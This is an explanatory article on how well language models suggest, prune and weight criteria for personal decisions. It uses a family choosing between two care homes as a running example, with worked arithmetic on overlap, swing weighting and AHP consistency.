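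The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The ten lay users had either consulted a nutrition professional or received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. The five models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dated from 2023 and 2024. Everyone wrote criteria for three tasks in nutrition or three in algebra, first from the task alone and then after reading three chatbot answers to it. These examples are typical:

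| Task | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a breakfast cereal | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fiber and for protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar in detail and explain its possible effects |
| Advise on losing weight | Leave out specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
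| Respond to a student's algebra mistake | Tell the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Point out the mistake, then ask questions that re-teach the step | Use proper notation and show the calculation step by step |

The experts drew on professional standards and considered what would help the person in the long run. The teachers, for example, wanted answers to correct the misunderstanding behind a mistake. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow and use the answer, so they asked for plain language, clear layout and food they could afford. The models' criteria mostly covered whether an answer did what the task asked.

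The model's criterion about weight loss is sensible, but the person asking may not know which diets are harmful and so may be unable to apply it. The dietitian's version includes that information. Similarly, a model might suggest "enough staff at night" to the family, while a nurse who had worked in care homes could tell them how many staff a floor of 30 residents needs.

Before seeing any answers, the models wrote about as many criteria on personalizing the advice as the dietitians did (an average of 2.4 against 2.2). But none of the models' criteria required the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, for example about the person's eating history, while the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 such criteria.

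Reading the answers made the groups' criteria more alike, because all the groups began to describe features of the answers. People also added criteria in response to missing or mistaken content, which the models did not do. For example, after one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion to exclude paleo diets and carb cycling. Models and experts sometimes contradicted each other. One model added a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian added one to avoid that term.

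Szymanski and colleagues gave the models short, simple instructions to match what they told the human participants, and they acknowledge that better prompts could produce better criteria. They found that the experts' and models' criteria differed in content, but they did not test whether grading with the experts' criteria gave more reliable results, so the practical value of the difference is still unknown. They advise having experts write criteria before seeing any answers and using models for routine checks. The family has no expert to start with, but it could show its list to a district nurse, or to a friend whose parent lives in a care home, and ask what each criterion should mean in practice.

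### A more favorable verdict on electric cars

Bohanec and two colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for criteria for buying an electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000. DeepSeek gave eight groups of criteria, from range and charging to resale value. ChatGPT later arranged its criteria in a tree with 29 basic criteria at the ends of its branches, and the researchers thought the tree was as good as the work of the best university students. They called listing criteria the most important contribution of language models to this kind of analysis and estimated that it could save days or even weeks of work.

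The verdicts differ partly because the researchers asked a different question. They judged whether the list was a valuable starting point, and Simon and Siebert also accept that such lists are. The researchers had decades of experience with DEX but relied on their own impressions, without rating scales or an expert list for comparison. Cars are also a familiar purchase that people discuss widely online.

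The faults that Simon and Siebert found are visible in DeepSeek's list too. It includes both range and battery size, with a note that larger batteries offer more range, and a heat pump because this improves efficiency in winter. A buyer who gave points for all three would count the same kilometers more than once. Some of this overlap can be handled in DEX, which combines the criteria on a branch with a table of rules instead of adding up scores. For example, a rule could make a big battery irrelevant once the range is good enough. But ChatGPT's tree put the heat pump under technology and range on another branch, so no single table of rules could correct for their overlap.

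ChatGPT could produce a good list of criteria, but it did not always apply them faithfully in the later stages. Its explanation of how it had evaluated the cars described adding up weighted scores, although the session had set up a DEX model, which uses rules. In another session it gave 3.15 as the result of a formula when the correct answer was 3.2. Bohanec and colleagues therefore recommend moving to specialized software once the criteria and their scales are ready.

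### Whether it helps to work in steps

Han and colleagues found something similar when they compared three approaches to generating criteria for legal questions with models. In the first, a single instruction told the model to carry out the whole decision method. In the second, the model followed the method in three steps within one conversation. The third divided the work among several agents, which are copies of the model with separate roles. Another model, Qwen3-30B, then judged which approach produced criteria closest to those of law students.

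With GPT-4o mini, the step-by-step conversation won in 40 of the 75 cases, the agents in 22 and the single instruction in 13. The step-by-step conversation also won clearly with two of the three small open models, but with the third, Qwen2.5, the agents beat it 38 to 32.

These results weakly support asking for criteria as a separate step. The judge picked the closest of three sets, so a method could win with a poor set if the other two were worse, and the researchers did not check its choices against human judgment. The benchmark was also limited. The students' agreed lists had only two or three criteria for each type of question, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of student annotations as invalid or inconsistent. Han and colleagues think the step-by-step conversation won because it gave broader coverage. If so, the judge may have favored long lists that happened to contain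 the students' criteria, much like the 20-item lists that Simon and Siebert marked down.

The method with the most humanlike criteria did not match people's decisions most often. GPT-4o mini reached the same decision as the students 80% of the time with the single instruction and 61% of the time when it worked in steps. A model can start from humanlike criteria and still go wrong when it weights them or scores the alternatives. This matters less for a family that wants only the criteria and intends to do the rest itself.

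### What may have changed with newer models

All of these experiments used models that are now old, and some were small even then. The most dated findings are probably the failures to follow instructions, such as producing means objectives despite being told not to, switching methods partway through, and making mistakes in simple sums. Current models handle much longer and more complicated tasks. They also usually reason before answering, which may give them some of the benefit that Simon and Siebert got from step-by-step guidance.

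Completeness has probably improved too. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, write rubrics for due diligence, the checks a company makes before a merger or major contract. Legal professionals had already written rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria for each of the four test tasks. When the model read the documents and wrote a rubric in one go, it covered 66% to 85% of the professionals' criteria, depending on the type of task.

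The researchers then had the model search the same documents in several ways, such as going through the contracts provision by provision and following each company or person from one document to the next. This raised average coverage to 88%. In their tests, each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. This suggests the family would do better to have the model go through the care-home contract clause by clause, and then the inspection report, than to ask it for another twenty criteria.

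The searches produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task. The researchers ranked these automatically and kept the top 60, which covered only 35% of the professionals' criteria. Someone who knew the professionals' list could have picked 60 that matched the 88% covered by the whole pool. The automatic ranking favored criteria that resembled many others, so it tended to keep repetitions, and it didn't test the model's own judgment. When the researchers asked a model to remove the less useful criteria, it removed too many good ones, and the list matched the professionals' rubric less well overall. This evidence comes from one field, and the same model wrote the criteria and judged the matches. Still, it suggests that a capable recent model can find most of what experts look for and still do poorly at choosing a short set.

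*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that when models write rubrics without examples, the criteria are broadly sensible but still vague, and match human ones only moderately. Giving the model rubrics from similar questions improved coverage but could also increase overlap among the criteria. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes that using more computation to write rubrics doesn't remove the mismatch between models' rubrics and people's. It cites a benchmark in which human-written rubrics led to more accurate judgments than model-written ones.

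The most consistently supported finding is therefore that models suggest good individual criteria more easily than they put together a good set. Studies have found this with small and large models, and for decisions as well as rubrics, but nobody has tested it on a personal choice like the family's. The lack of personal detail may be easier to fix, since the family has already asked the model to start with questions.

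## Cutting the list down to a usable set

By now the family might have 25 candidate criteria, most of them sensible and several about falls. Scoring two homes on all 25 would take a lot of work, and overlapping criteria can change which home comes out ahead. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British public servants, recommends using as few criteria as a well-founded decision allows. It gives six to twenty as the usual range for public decisions, and a choice between two care homes should need fewer.

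### Simon and Siebert's four steps

After rating the model's lists, Simon and Siebert proposed a procedure that divides the work between people and a model:

1. People write their own list of objectives, and then a model writes another. The prompt describes the decision, explains what makes a set of objectives good, and suggests ways to think of more.
2. People merge the two lists by hand. An objective that appears on only one list stays if it is essential and does not repeat another.
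3. The model rewords the merged objectives so that each one is controllable, measurable, operational and understandable. People then group similar objectives and deal with any that depend on each other.
4. Everyone making the decision checks whether the set reflects what matters in it. If something is wrong they return to an earlier step, or even to the first one if they have misunderstood the decision.

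People write their own lists before seeing the model's so that it doesn't anchor them, and because writing a list helps them understand the decision. They can also anchor each other. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney advises everyone involved to list their values separately, because a group that lists them together comes up with a narrower range. So the daughter, her brother and their mother should each make a list before anyone opens a chatbot.

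People should do the merging because it takes judgment to decide which objectives are essential, and even which are duplicates. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes rubrics from the viewpoints of several roles and sometimes produces identical criteria. The system deletes exact duplicates but doesn't have a model merge similar ones, because the model's judgment of what is redundant may be biased. Another reason to keep similar criteria is that agreement between roles may be a sign of importance. The family could note which items recur and consider this when setting the weights, without scoring the same thing twice.

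The third step follows from the ratings, in which the model did well on single objectives but badly on sets. Simon and Siebert don't explain why the model's half of this step comes first, but the order makes sense because overlap is easier to see once the wording is clear, and people can catch any new overlap the rewording introduces. People can also reject the model's changes. The final check is there because each objective can improve while the list as a whole still gives an unbalanced view of the decision.

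If the family asks a chatbot to check the whole set, it should expect the chatbot to find problems even in a good list. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They took 60 rubrics written by experts and made eight damaged copies of each, every copy with a different kind of fault, such as redundant criteria. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to name the fault in each original and copy, or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The family can still ask a chatbot to point out possible duplicates, because noticing that two items overlap is easier than naming the exact kind of fault.

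### From 21 objectives to six

Simon and Siebert demonstrate the procedure on energy decisions in the US Department of Defense. They start with nine objectives from people and twelve from a model.

The combined set had nine objectives. Six were on both lists: keeping operations going when the energy supply fails, protecting the environment, depending less on vulnerable or hostile sources, mission readiness, the safety of personnel, and cost-effectiveness. The other three were on only one list but seemed essential and not redundant: lower energy consumption, from the human list, and security against hostile interference and a lighter logistical burden, from the model's.

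The other six objectives disappeared at this point without explanation. They included domestic energy jobs and political friction from the human list, and the health effects of producing and using energy from the model's list. Dropping health effects is questionable, because "safety of personnel" doesn't obviously cover people who live near a fuel depot. When the family drops an item, it should write down why so that someone can object.

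The model then reworded the nine. Some changes helped, such as specifying that the environment meant air, water and land. But "Minimize energy consumption" became "Minimize total energy use without reducing mission capability", which put two objectives on one line. The human half of the step reduced the nine to six:

| Objective after rewording | What Simon and Siebert did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain operations during supply disruptions; protect energy systems from attack | Merged them into "Minimize vulnerability of supply and logistics" | To make the list more concise |
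| Value delivered per dollar spent on energy | Changed it to net economic impact | Other objectives already cover the benefits that aren't financial |
| Total energy use without reducing mission capability | Changed it to mission capability | Other objectives already cover the effects of using energy |
| Operational readiness | Removed it | It matters only as a means to mission capability |
| Weight, volume and complexity of energy systems | Removed it | Other objectives already cover its costs and its effect on operations |
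| Environment; hostile or unreliable sources; safety of personnel | Kept all three | |

The cuts were necessary to avoid counting the same benefits twice. For example, using less energy saves money and reduces pollution, and the list already had an objective for each, so energy use was not scored separately.

The final six objectives still seem to overlap. Relying on hostile or unreliable sources is one way a supply can be vulnerable, yet both objectives are still on the list. Vulnerability may also be only a means to an end.

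The demonstration doesn't test the procedure. Simon and Siebert made up the first human list, which they did not intend to be good, and they describe the final check only as something that might happen. They did the merging and cutting themselves, and Simon already knew the decision well from his earlier paper. They expect the procedure to help individuals with smaller decisions even without a decision analyst, but no one has tested that either.

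### How overlap can change the choice

Suppose the family's list has five items: safety, staff ratio, night nursing, inspection rating and daily contentment. Home A scores 80 on each of the first four, and Home B scores 50. For contentment, Home A scores 40 and Home B 80. If all five count equally, the totals are:

- Home A: (80 + 80 + 80 + 80 + 40) / 5 = 72
- Home B: (50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 80) / 5 = 56

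Home A wins easily. But if the family cares about staffing, night nursing and the inspection rating only because they indicate how safe their mother would be, the first four items are really one criterion. Merging them gives:

- Home A: (80 + 40) / 2 = 60
- Home B: (50 + 80) / 2 = 65

Home B now wins, even though neither home has changed. In the longer list, safety had four-fifths of the weight, although nobody had decided that it should. Even one duplicate would have been enough to put Home A ahead, since it wins by about 67 to 60 when the list contains only safety, staff ratio and contentment.

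Home A ranks first whenever safety has more than about 57% of the weight. The family may well believe that safety deserves that much, in which case Home A is the right choice. But the family should choose that weight deliberately, rather than end up with it because a chatbot described safety in four different ways.

The family would be only partly protected if they chose the weights themselves. Marttunen and colleagues describe research on "splitting bias", which found that people may give an objective more total weight when it is split into parts, even though the parts add no new information. Someone who would give safety half the weight might give its four versions well over half in total.

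The same problem affects the rubrics that developers use to grade AI models. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative, but it scores higher when all the criteria count equally because it makes a recommendation, which satisfies three overlapping criteria.

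### Three questions for cutting the list

The family can find most of the overlap by asking three questions about the items on its list.

The family should keep asking why each item matters until the answer stops changing. For staff ratio, the answers lead to safety, which is already on the list.

A criterion may matter for more than one reason. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, preventing accidents protects lives and the environment, but it also keeps the pipeline running, which saves on repairs and brings in revenue. Similarly, having more staff may help a care home respond faster to a fall and also give carers time to chat with residents. The family should therefore stop scoring staff ratio separately and use it as evidence when scoring both safety and contentment. Such evidence is needed because a visitor can't observe safety directly but can find out how many carers are on duty.

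The inspection rating summarizes other people's findings, and a higher rating would not in itself help their mother. The family should read the full report and consider each finding under the criterion it concerns.

The family can ask "why" too many times. Safety and contentment both matter because the family wants their mother to have a good life, but "a good life" is too broad for comparing two homes. The family should stop at the last answer that still shows how the homes differ.

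Asking "why" leads from means to ends, but the family also has to decide what belongs under a broad criterion such as contentment. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for the British public sector, recommends that the items under an objective be different cases of it, not ways of achieving it. In its example, a training center's capacity can include indoor and outdoor capacity but not the number of trainers, since hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity. By the same rule, contentment can include food, company and keeping her own hours, but not "has an activities coordinator", which is one way of providing company.

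Two criteria can be merged if it is hard to imagine an option that does well on one and badly on the other. When choosing a care home, "safety" and "few falls" can be merged for this reason. Safety and freedom to move around have to stay separate, because a home could prevent falls by keeping residents in their chairs.

Sometimes two items can diverge and one still doesn't need its own score. A home with plenty of staff could be unsafe if they were badly trained, but that doesn't make staffing valuable for its own sake. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives a better test. A drug company, for example, might have to choose between two compounds that are identical on every criterion, including expected profit, except that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that compound, it must value something besides profit.

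The family can imagine two homes that are equally safe, pleasant and expensive, but one has more staff per resident. If nobody minds which one their mother lives in, staff ratio does not need its own score. If the daughter still prefers the better-staffed home, she should ask why. She may find that she also cares about how the home treats its carers, which was not on the list.

Two objectives should not be merged just because the alternatives score similarly on both. Marttunen and colleagues give three possible reasons for the similarity. The objectives may overlap, one may be a means to the other, or both may have a common cause. In their example of a common cause, poor repair of sewer pipes leads to both polluted groundwater and pipe failures. Similarly, a good manager might give a care home both fewer falls and better food, but these are separate benefits and the family should count both.

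Other items are hard to score separately because the value of each depends on the other. People often notice this when they try to judge an item and answer "it depends", which the Government Analysis Function treats as a warning sign. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests two simple remedies. One is to combine the items, so that "has a garden" and "staff have time for outings" become "how often she gets outdoors". The other is to set a minimum and reject any alternative that falls below it. The value of good night nursing may depend on whether anyone is awake to answer a call. If the family rules out every home where nobody is awake at night, it can score the nursing by itself.

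**Do the alternatives differ on this item?** If both homes have an elevator, the family can't use that item to choose between them, however important it is. Marttunen and colleagues recommend asking separately how important an objective is in general and how much the alternatives differ on it, because people tend to insist on keeping important objectives even when the differences are small. An older test is whether the best choice could change if the objective were left out, but Marttunen and colleagues think this is too hard to work out in one's head.

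One test of how much harm cutting could do used a Swiss wastewater plan with 19 objectives, 13 alternatives and ten stakeholders with their own weights. Removing six of the less relevant objectives changed the top choice for only one stakeholder, whose first and second choices swapped places. The ranking was stable partly because the same alternatives did well on many of the objectives, so the remaining objectives could substitute for those removed.

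The family can't rely on this, because its two main criteria favor different homes. Home A is better on safety and Home B on contentment, so dropping either criterion would decide the choice.

*Multi-criteria analysis* adds two cautions about dropping an item because the alternatives seem alike. People may have assumed they are alike without checking, and an alternative that turns up later may differ. The family should move such items to a separate list, check them on a visit, and reconsider them if a third home has a room.

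Here is how some other candidates might fare:

| Candidate criterion | What the family finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm by the bed | It matters because help would come sooner after a fall | Uses it as evidence for safety |
| Close to a bus stop | It shortens the daughter's journey and makes visits easier, which gives her mother company | Keeps "daughter's journey" as a criterion and considers the visits under contentment |
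| Residents keep their own hours | Their mother would miss this even if the food and company were good | Keeps it as part of contentment |
| Elevator | Both homes have one | Moves it to the separate list |
| Monthly cost | Both homes are within the limit, but they differ by 200 | Keeps it as a criterion |

This leaves safety, daily contentment, the daughter's journey and monthly cost. Contentment is now harder to score because it covers so much. Marttunen and colleagues warn that a merged objective can be too broad to measure as a whole, and that it may get less weight than its parts would have had separately. The family should keep the parts of contentment written underneath it, so that nobody scores Home B on its food alone. Marttunen and colleagues also point out that people may not accept the removal of an objective they care about. If the brother suggested one of the dropped items, he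 should be able to see what happened to it.

### When the family can't answer

All three questions assume that the family knows what effect each item has, but it may not for an item like "few agency staff at night" (agency staff are temporary workers from an outside company). The family could then drop an item that matters a lot, or score two signs of the same problem separately.

A chatbot will readily give a reason, for example that temporary carers don't know the residents and may not notice when one of them is unwell. This is plausible, but the family can't tell from it whether the effect is real or how large it is. The explanation is more useful as something to check with someone who knows.

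The Government Analysis Function recommends basing judgments of how well each option performs on objective evidence where possible. Where there is none, they should come from subject experts and not from the people making the decision. In that role, experts should leave their own preferences out. A nurse can therefore tell the family what agency staffing does, but not whether safety should count for more than contentment. The family could ask:

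- Does the use of agency staff at night affect someone like our mother, and how do you know?
- How big would the difference between two homes have to be before it worried you?
- If we already knew how many falls each home had, would the share of agency staff tell us anything more?

The family can use the last question to check whether criteria overlap. If the answer is no, they can treat agency staffing as part of the evidence on safety. If the nurse says agency staffing also affects whether residents see a familiar face at night, it matters for contentment too.

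The person answering should have no stake in the choice. The manager of Home A can provide staffing figures but has an interest in how the family interprets them, so a district nurse or the mother's doctor would be a better judge. Inspection reports can help establish the facts about each home, and published research can help show whether agency staffing matters in general. A chatbot can help the family find this research, as long as someone reads the sources.

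Only their mother can answer some of the questions. An expert may know how residents usually react to sharing a bathroom, but not how much she would mind it.

If nobody can settle the point in the three weeks available, the family can work out how much the answer would matter. Suppose Home B uses more agency staff at night, which the family has not yet included in its scores. With safety and contentment counting equally, Home B leads Home A by 65 to 60, and its safety score would have to fall from 50 to below 40 for Home A to overtake it. The family can then ask the nurse whether agency staffing could plausibly reduce safety that much.

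## Ranking and weighting the criteria

The family has narrowed its list to safety, daily contentment, the daughter's journey and monthly cost. If both homes are equally easy for her to reach, three criteria remain. Home A is safer and cheaper, but their mother would be more content in Home B, so the choice depends on how much each advantage matters.

A chatbot will rank the three criteria on request, probably with safety first and cost last. The family may agree with that order, but they can't choose a home from the order alone. Weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 fit the order and put Home A ahead, but weights of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03 also fit it and put Home B ahead.

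### Why importance is not a weight

A ranking by importance also leaves out how much the alternatives differ. Money matters to most families, but if Home B cost only 1 a month more than Home A, cost should have almost no effect on the choice. If it cost 2,000 more, cost might decide it. Parnell and Trainor (2009) explain that a criterion's weight depends on both its importance and the range over which it varies. They add that many analysts who don't know the theory consider only importance. A model that ranks criteria before anyone has mentioned the prices makes the same mistake, because it can't take the price difference into account.

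The effect of range is easiest to see in the formula that most weighting methods use. It multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results:

Total = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Here s₁ is the alternative's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. Wu and colleagues point out that the formula separates evidence (the scores) from preferences (the weights), so people can change their weights without rescoring the alternatives.

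The family already has scores for safety and contentment, on scales that run from the worst home it can imagine to the best. For cost, it gives the cheaper home 100 and the dearer one 0. A weight of 0.30 for cost seems modest, and the family splits the rest equally:

| Criterion | Weight | Home A's score | Home B's score | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.35 | 80 | 50 | 28 | 17.5 |
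| Contentment | 0.35 | 40 | 80 | 14 | 28 |
| Cost | 0.30 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 72 | 45.5 |

Home A wins easily, but only because the weights make saving 200 a month worth as much as 86 points of safety (0.30 / 0.35 × 100). The 100 points for cost cover a difference of 200 a month, while the 100 points for safety cover the full range from the worst home to the best. Few families would give up that much safety to save 200 a month if asked directly.

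Changing the scale can also change the winner, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the family scores cost from 0 at 4,300 a month, the most it can pay, to 100 at 3,300. Home A then scores 30 on cost and Home B scores 10. With a cost weight of 0.15 and the rest split equally among the other criteria, Home B wins by 56.75 to 55.5. On the original scale, Home A wins by 66 to 55.25 with the same weights. A chatbot's suggestion of "15% for cost" therefore has no definite meaning until someone sets the ends of the scale.

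### Swing weighting

Swing weighting solves this by asking about specific improvements. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls it the critical element of the analysis, because it takes account of the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion. The family could do it like this:

1. For each criterion, write down the worst and best levels among the alternatives. For safety these are 50 and 80, for contentment 40 and 80, and for cost 4,200 and 4,000 a month.
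2. Imagine a home with the worst level of everything. It is only as safe as Home B, their mother is only as contented as in Home A, and it costs 4,200.
3. Decide which single improvement, or "swing", from worst to best would be most welcome, and rate it 100.
4. Rate the other swings against that one. A swing that is half as valuable gets 50.
5. Divide each rating by the sum of the ratings to get the weights.
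6. Rescore the homes so that the worst level on each criterion is 0 and the best is 100, then apply the formula.

Suppose the family rates the swing in contentment at 100, the swing in safety at 75 and the saving of 200 a month at 15. Dividing each rating by the total of 190 gives weights of about 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08. Home B then scores higher, by about 53 to 47.

Equal steps on a scale may not be equally valuable to the family. In its interviews, *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combined swing weighting with a question about which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best. If a safety score of 60 feels halfway between 50 and 80, the first ten points are worth as much as the next twenty, and the family should adjust its scores. The researchers also checked whether people accepted the conditions under which adding up the values makes sense.

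Some people's preferences don't fit a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a study of how people would prioritize patients for kidneys, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. A family with a firm minimum for safety should therefore rule out any option that falls below it before weighting the criteria.

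### What 200 a month is worth

The family may find it hard to choose an exact weight for cost, but it can work out where the answer changes. Go back to the original scores and call the cost weight c, with the rest split equally between safety and contentment. The totals are:

- Home A: 100c + 60(1 − c)
- Home B: 65(1 − c)

Home B wins only if 5(1 − c) is greater than 100c, which means that c must be below 5/105, or about 0.048.

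Hardly anyone can tell whether cost deserves 4% or 6% of the weight, so it helps to restate the weight as a trade-off. Home B is 40 points ahead on contentment and 30 behind on safety. If a point counts the same on both, the family would be paying 200 a month for a net gain equal to 10 points of contentment. Home B is the better choice only if that gain is worth more than 200 a month to them.

The equal split between safety and contentment is also a judgment, and the result is sensitive to it. If safety gets 55% of the weight not assigned to cost and contentment gets 45%, the break-even weight for cost falls to about 0.015.

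A model can calculate that 200 a month is 2,400 a year, and could estimate how long their mother's savings would last at each price. But it cannot determine how much the money matters to this family. The brother might have to take on extra shifts to pay his share, or he might barely notice the expense. Even if the family explains all this, facts about care homes can't settle whether their mother's evenings are worth his extra shifts, so someone still has to decide.

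People often need to agree only on a range for each weight. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this idea by comparing language models on four criteria. Without any weights, one model beats another only if no criterion favors the other. The researchers then set limits on the weights and accepted a winner only if it won with every set of weights within them. One set of limits allowed safety, but no other criterion, to outweigh the other three together. This settled 518 comparisons in which three criteria opposed one, and left open another 238 in which the lone criterion was safety. If everyone in the family values 200 a month at between 2 and 6 points of contentment, Home B wins throughout that range and they don't need to agree on an exact value. If their range is 5 to 20, the winner depends on the value they choose, so they need to discuss it.

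### The analytic hierarchy process

Many systems that use models to set weights, including CritLens, use another method, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980. People compare two criteria at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. The scale runs from 1 (equal importance) through 3 (slight preference), 5 (clear preference) and 7 (very strong preference) to 9 (extreme preference).

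Suppose the family answers 3 to each question: safety over contentment, contentment over cost, and safety over cost. These answers and their reciprocals fill a matrix:

| | Safety | Contentment | Cost | Row multiplied | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| Contentment | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

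Each weight is the cube root for that row divided by 3.56, the sum of the cube roots. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes the standard method, which takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. For three criteria, both methods give the same result. Han and colleagues use a simpler averaging method, which would give weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

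The family's answers don't quite fit together. If safety is three times as important as contentment, and contentment three times as important as cost, then safety should be nine times as important as cost, but the family said three. The consistency ratio measures how serious such conflicts are:

1. Multiply each entry in the safety row by the weight of its column, add the results and divide by the weight of safety. This gives about 3.135, and so do the other two rows. With perfectly consistent answers it would be 3, the number of criteria.
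2. Subtract 3, then divide by 2, which is one less than the number of criteria. This gives 0.068.
3. Divide by the "random index", the average result for matrices of the same size filled in at random. For three criteria it is 0.58, so the ratio is about 0.12.

The usual limit is 0.1, so the family should review its answers. If it decides that safety is four times as important as cost, the ratio falls to 0.06.

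A low consistency ratio does not make the weights right. If the family had answered 9 for safety over cost, the ratio would have been 0 and the weights 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The family could have given those answers before learning either price, and they would be just as consistent if Home B cost 2,000 more instead of 200. The most serious objection to using AHP this way is that its questions are about importance in general and leave out how much the options differ on each criterion.

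The scale also causes problems. Someone who considers safety slightly more important than contentment has to answer 3, which gives safety 75% of the weight when those are the only two criteria. The scale also stops at 9. A person who thinks safety is five times as important as contentment, and contentment five times as important as cost, would need to answer 25 for safety over cost. The closest available answer is 9, which puts the consistency ratio just above 0.1 even though the person's views are consistent.

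In the full method, people also compare the alternatives in pairs, and each alternative's score is its share of the total on that criterion. As a result, adding an alternative that nobody wants can reverse the order of the others. With safety and contentment weighted equally, Home B leads Home A by 0.53 to 0.47. Adding Home C, which matches Home B on contentment but scores only 10 for safety, changes the shares and puts Home A ahead of Home B by 0.386 to 0.379, although neither A nor B has changed. Versions of AHP that score each alternative against the best one avoid this particular reversal, as do fixed scales from 0 to 100.

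The method also requires more comparisons as the list grows, from three for three criteria to 45 for ten. An expert who advised on CritLens said that with more than four criteria, people struggle to find which of their answers conflict.

### How consistent are a model's comparisons?

A model can easily answer all 45 questions needed to fill in the matrix, but its answers may be inconsistent. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write complete sets of criteria and comparisons for 20 decisions in fields such as travel, health and finance. Of the 117 resulting matrices, 67 (57.3%) met the consistency ratio limit of 0.1. The average ratio was 0.105 and the worst was 0.404. *Doc2AHP* (2026) attributes this kind of inconsistency to prompting a model directly for the whole analysis, which often produces answers without the logic that should connect them.

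The many discarded annotations from Han and colleagues' law students suggest that people are not reliably consistent either. CritLens can repair a matrix automatically. It starts with the entries that affect the ratio most and looks for values that meet the limit while staying as close as possible to the original weights. All 117 matrices passed after the repair, with an average ratio of 0.007.

The repair makes the numbers consistent but doesn't check whether they reflect what the user thinks. CritLens also lets users correct their answers by hand, which is slower but makes them think about what they mean. In the Paris hotel case, the professor changed some weights, and the ratio for one group of criteria rose to 0.183. A display showed that most of the conflict came from flexible cancellation. Three small changes to its comparison with another criterion lowered the ratio to 0.080.

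*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* calculates the comparisons from a statistical measure of distance instead of having people make them. The resulting weights are reproducible, but that doesn't give the family a reason to adopt them.

### Do a model's weights match people's?

In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score 13 local climate policies on 11 criteria, nine of which concerned quality of life. They ranked the policies with TOPSIS, which favors options close to an imaginary best one and far from an imaginary worst one. Members of their research group, mostly students, had studied the policies and scored many of them on the nine quality-of-life criteria. Of the 11 policies that appeared in both exercises, the same four ranked highest in both, led by two programs for safer and more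 accessible streets. Bina and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's scores were good enough to start a discussion.

When the group's ranking and GPT-4's both use TOPSIS and only the nine shared criteria, the top four options are in the same order, but the order of the other seven is closer to reversed than to matching. Food rescue programs, which distribute surplus food, came fifth in the group's ranking and last in GPT-4's.

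All the criteria had equal weights, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 would weight them as people do. The weights can greatly affect the ranking, though. GPT-4's scores put electrifying city vehicles second of the 13 policies when only the two climate criteria counted, and ninth when only quality of life did. *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* reports testing another system's weights by asking a model to choose between them and an altered set, which can't show what the people making the decision would want.

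The most direct comparison with people comes from hotel rooms. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price and features. From these choices they estimated how much extra each model would have a user pay for a feature, and set the results beside those of a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The amounts are in Hong Kong dollars per night:

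| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Wine and beer in the mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

Weighting criteria is the same kind of judgment as deciding what 10 points of contentment are worth per month. All three models' values for the club and free cancellation were far higher than the guests', and their values for the view were lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model, was closest to the guests on everything except the view. Reusens and colleagues use the guests' figures only as a reference point, since one hotel's guests don't define the right answer.

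The models' values also depended on the wording. The prompt described the club in more detail than the other features, and cutting that description reduced Llama's figure from 1,874 to 864. A home whose brochure describes its garden at length might benefit in the same way if the family pasted the brochure into a chatbot.

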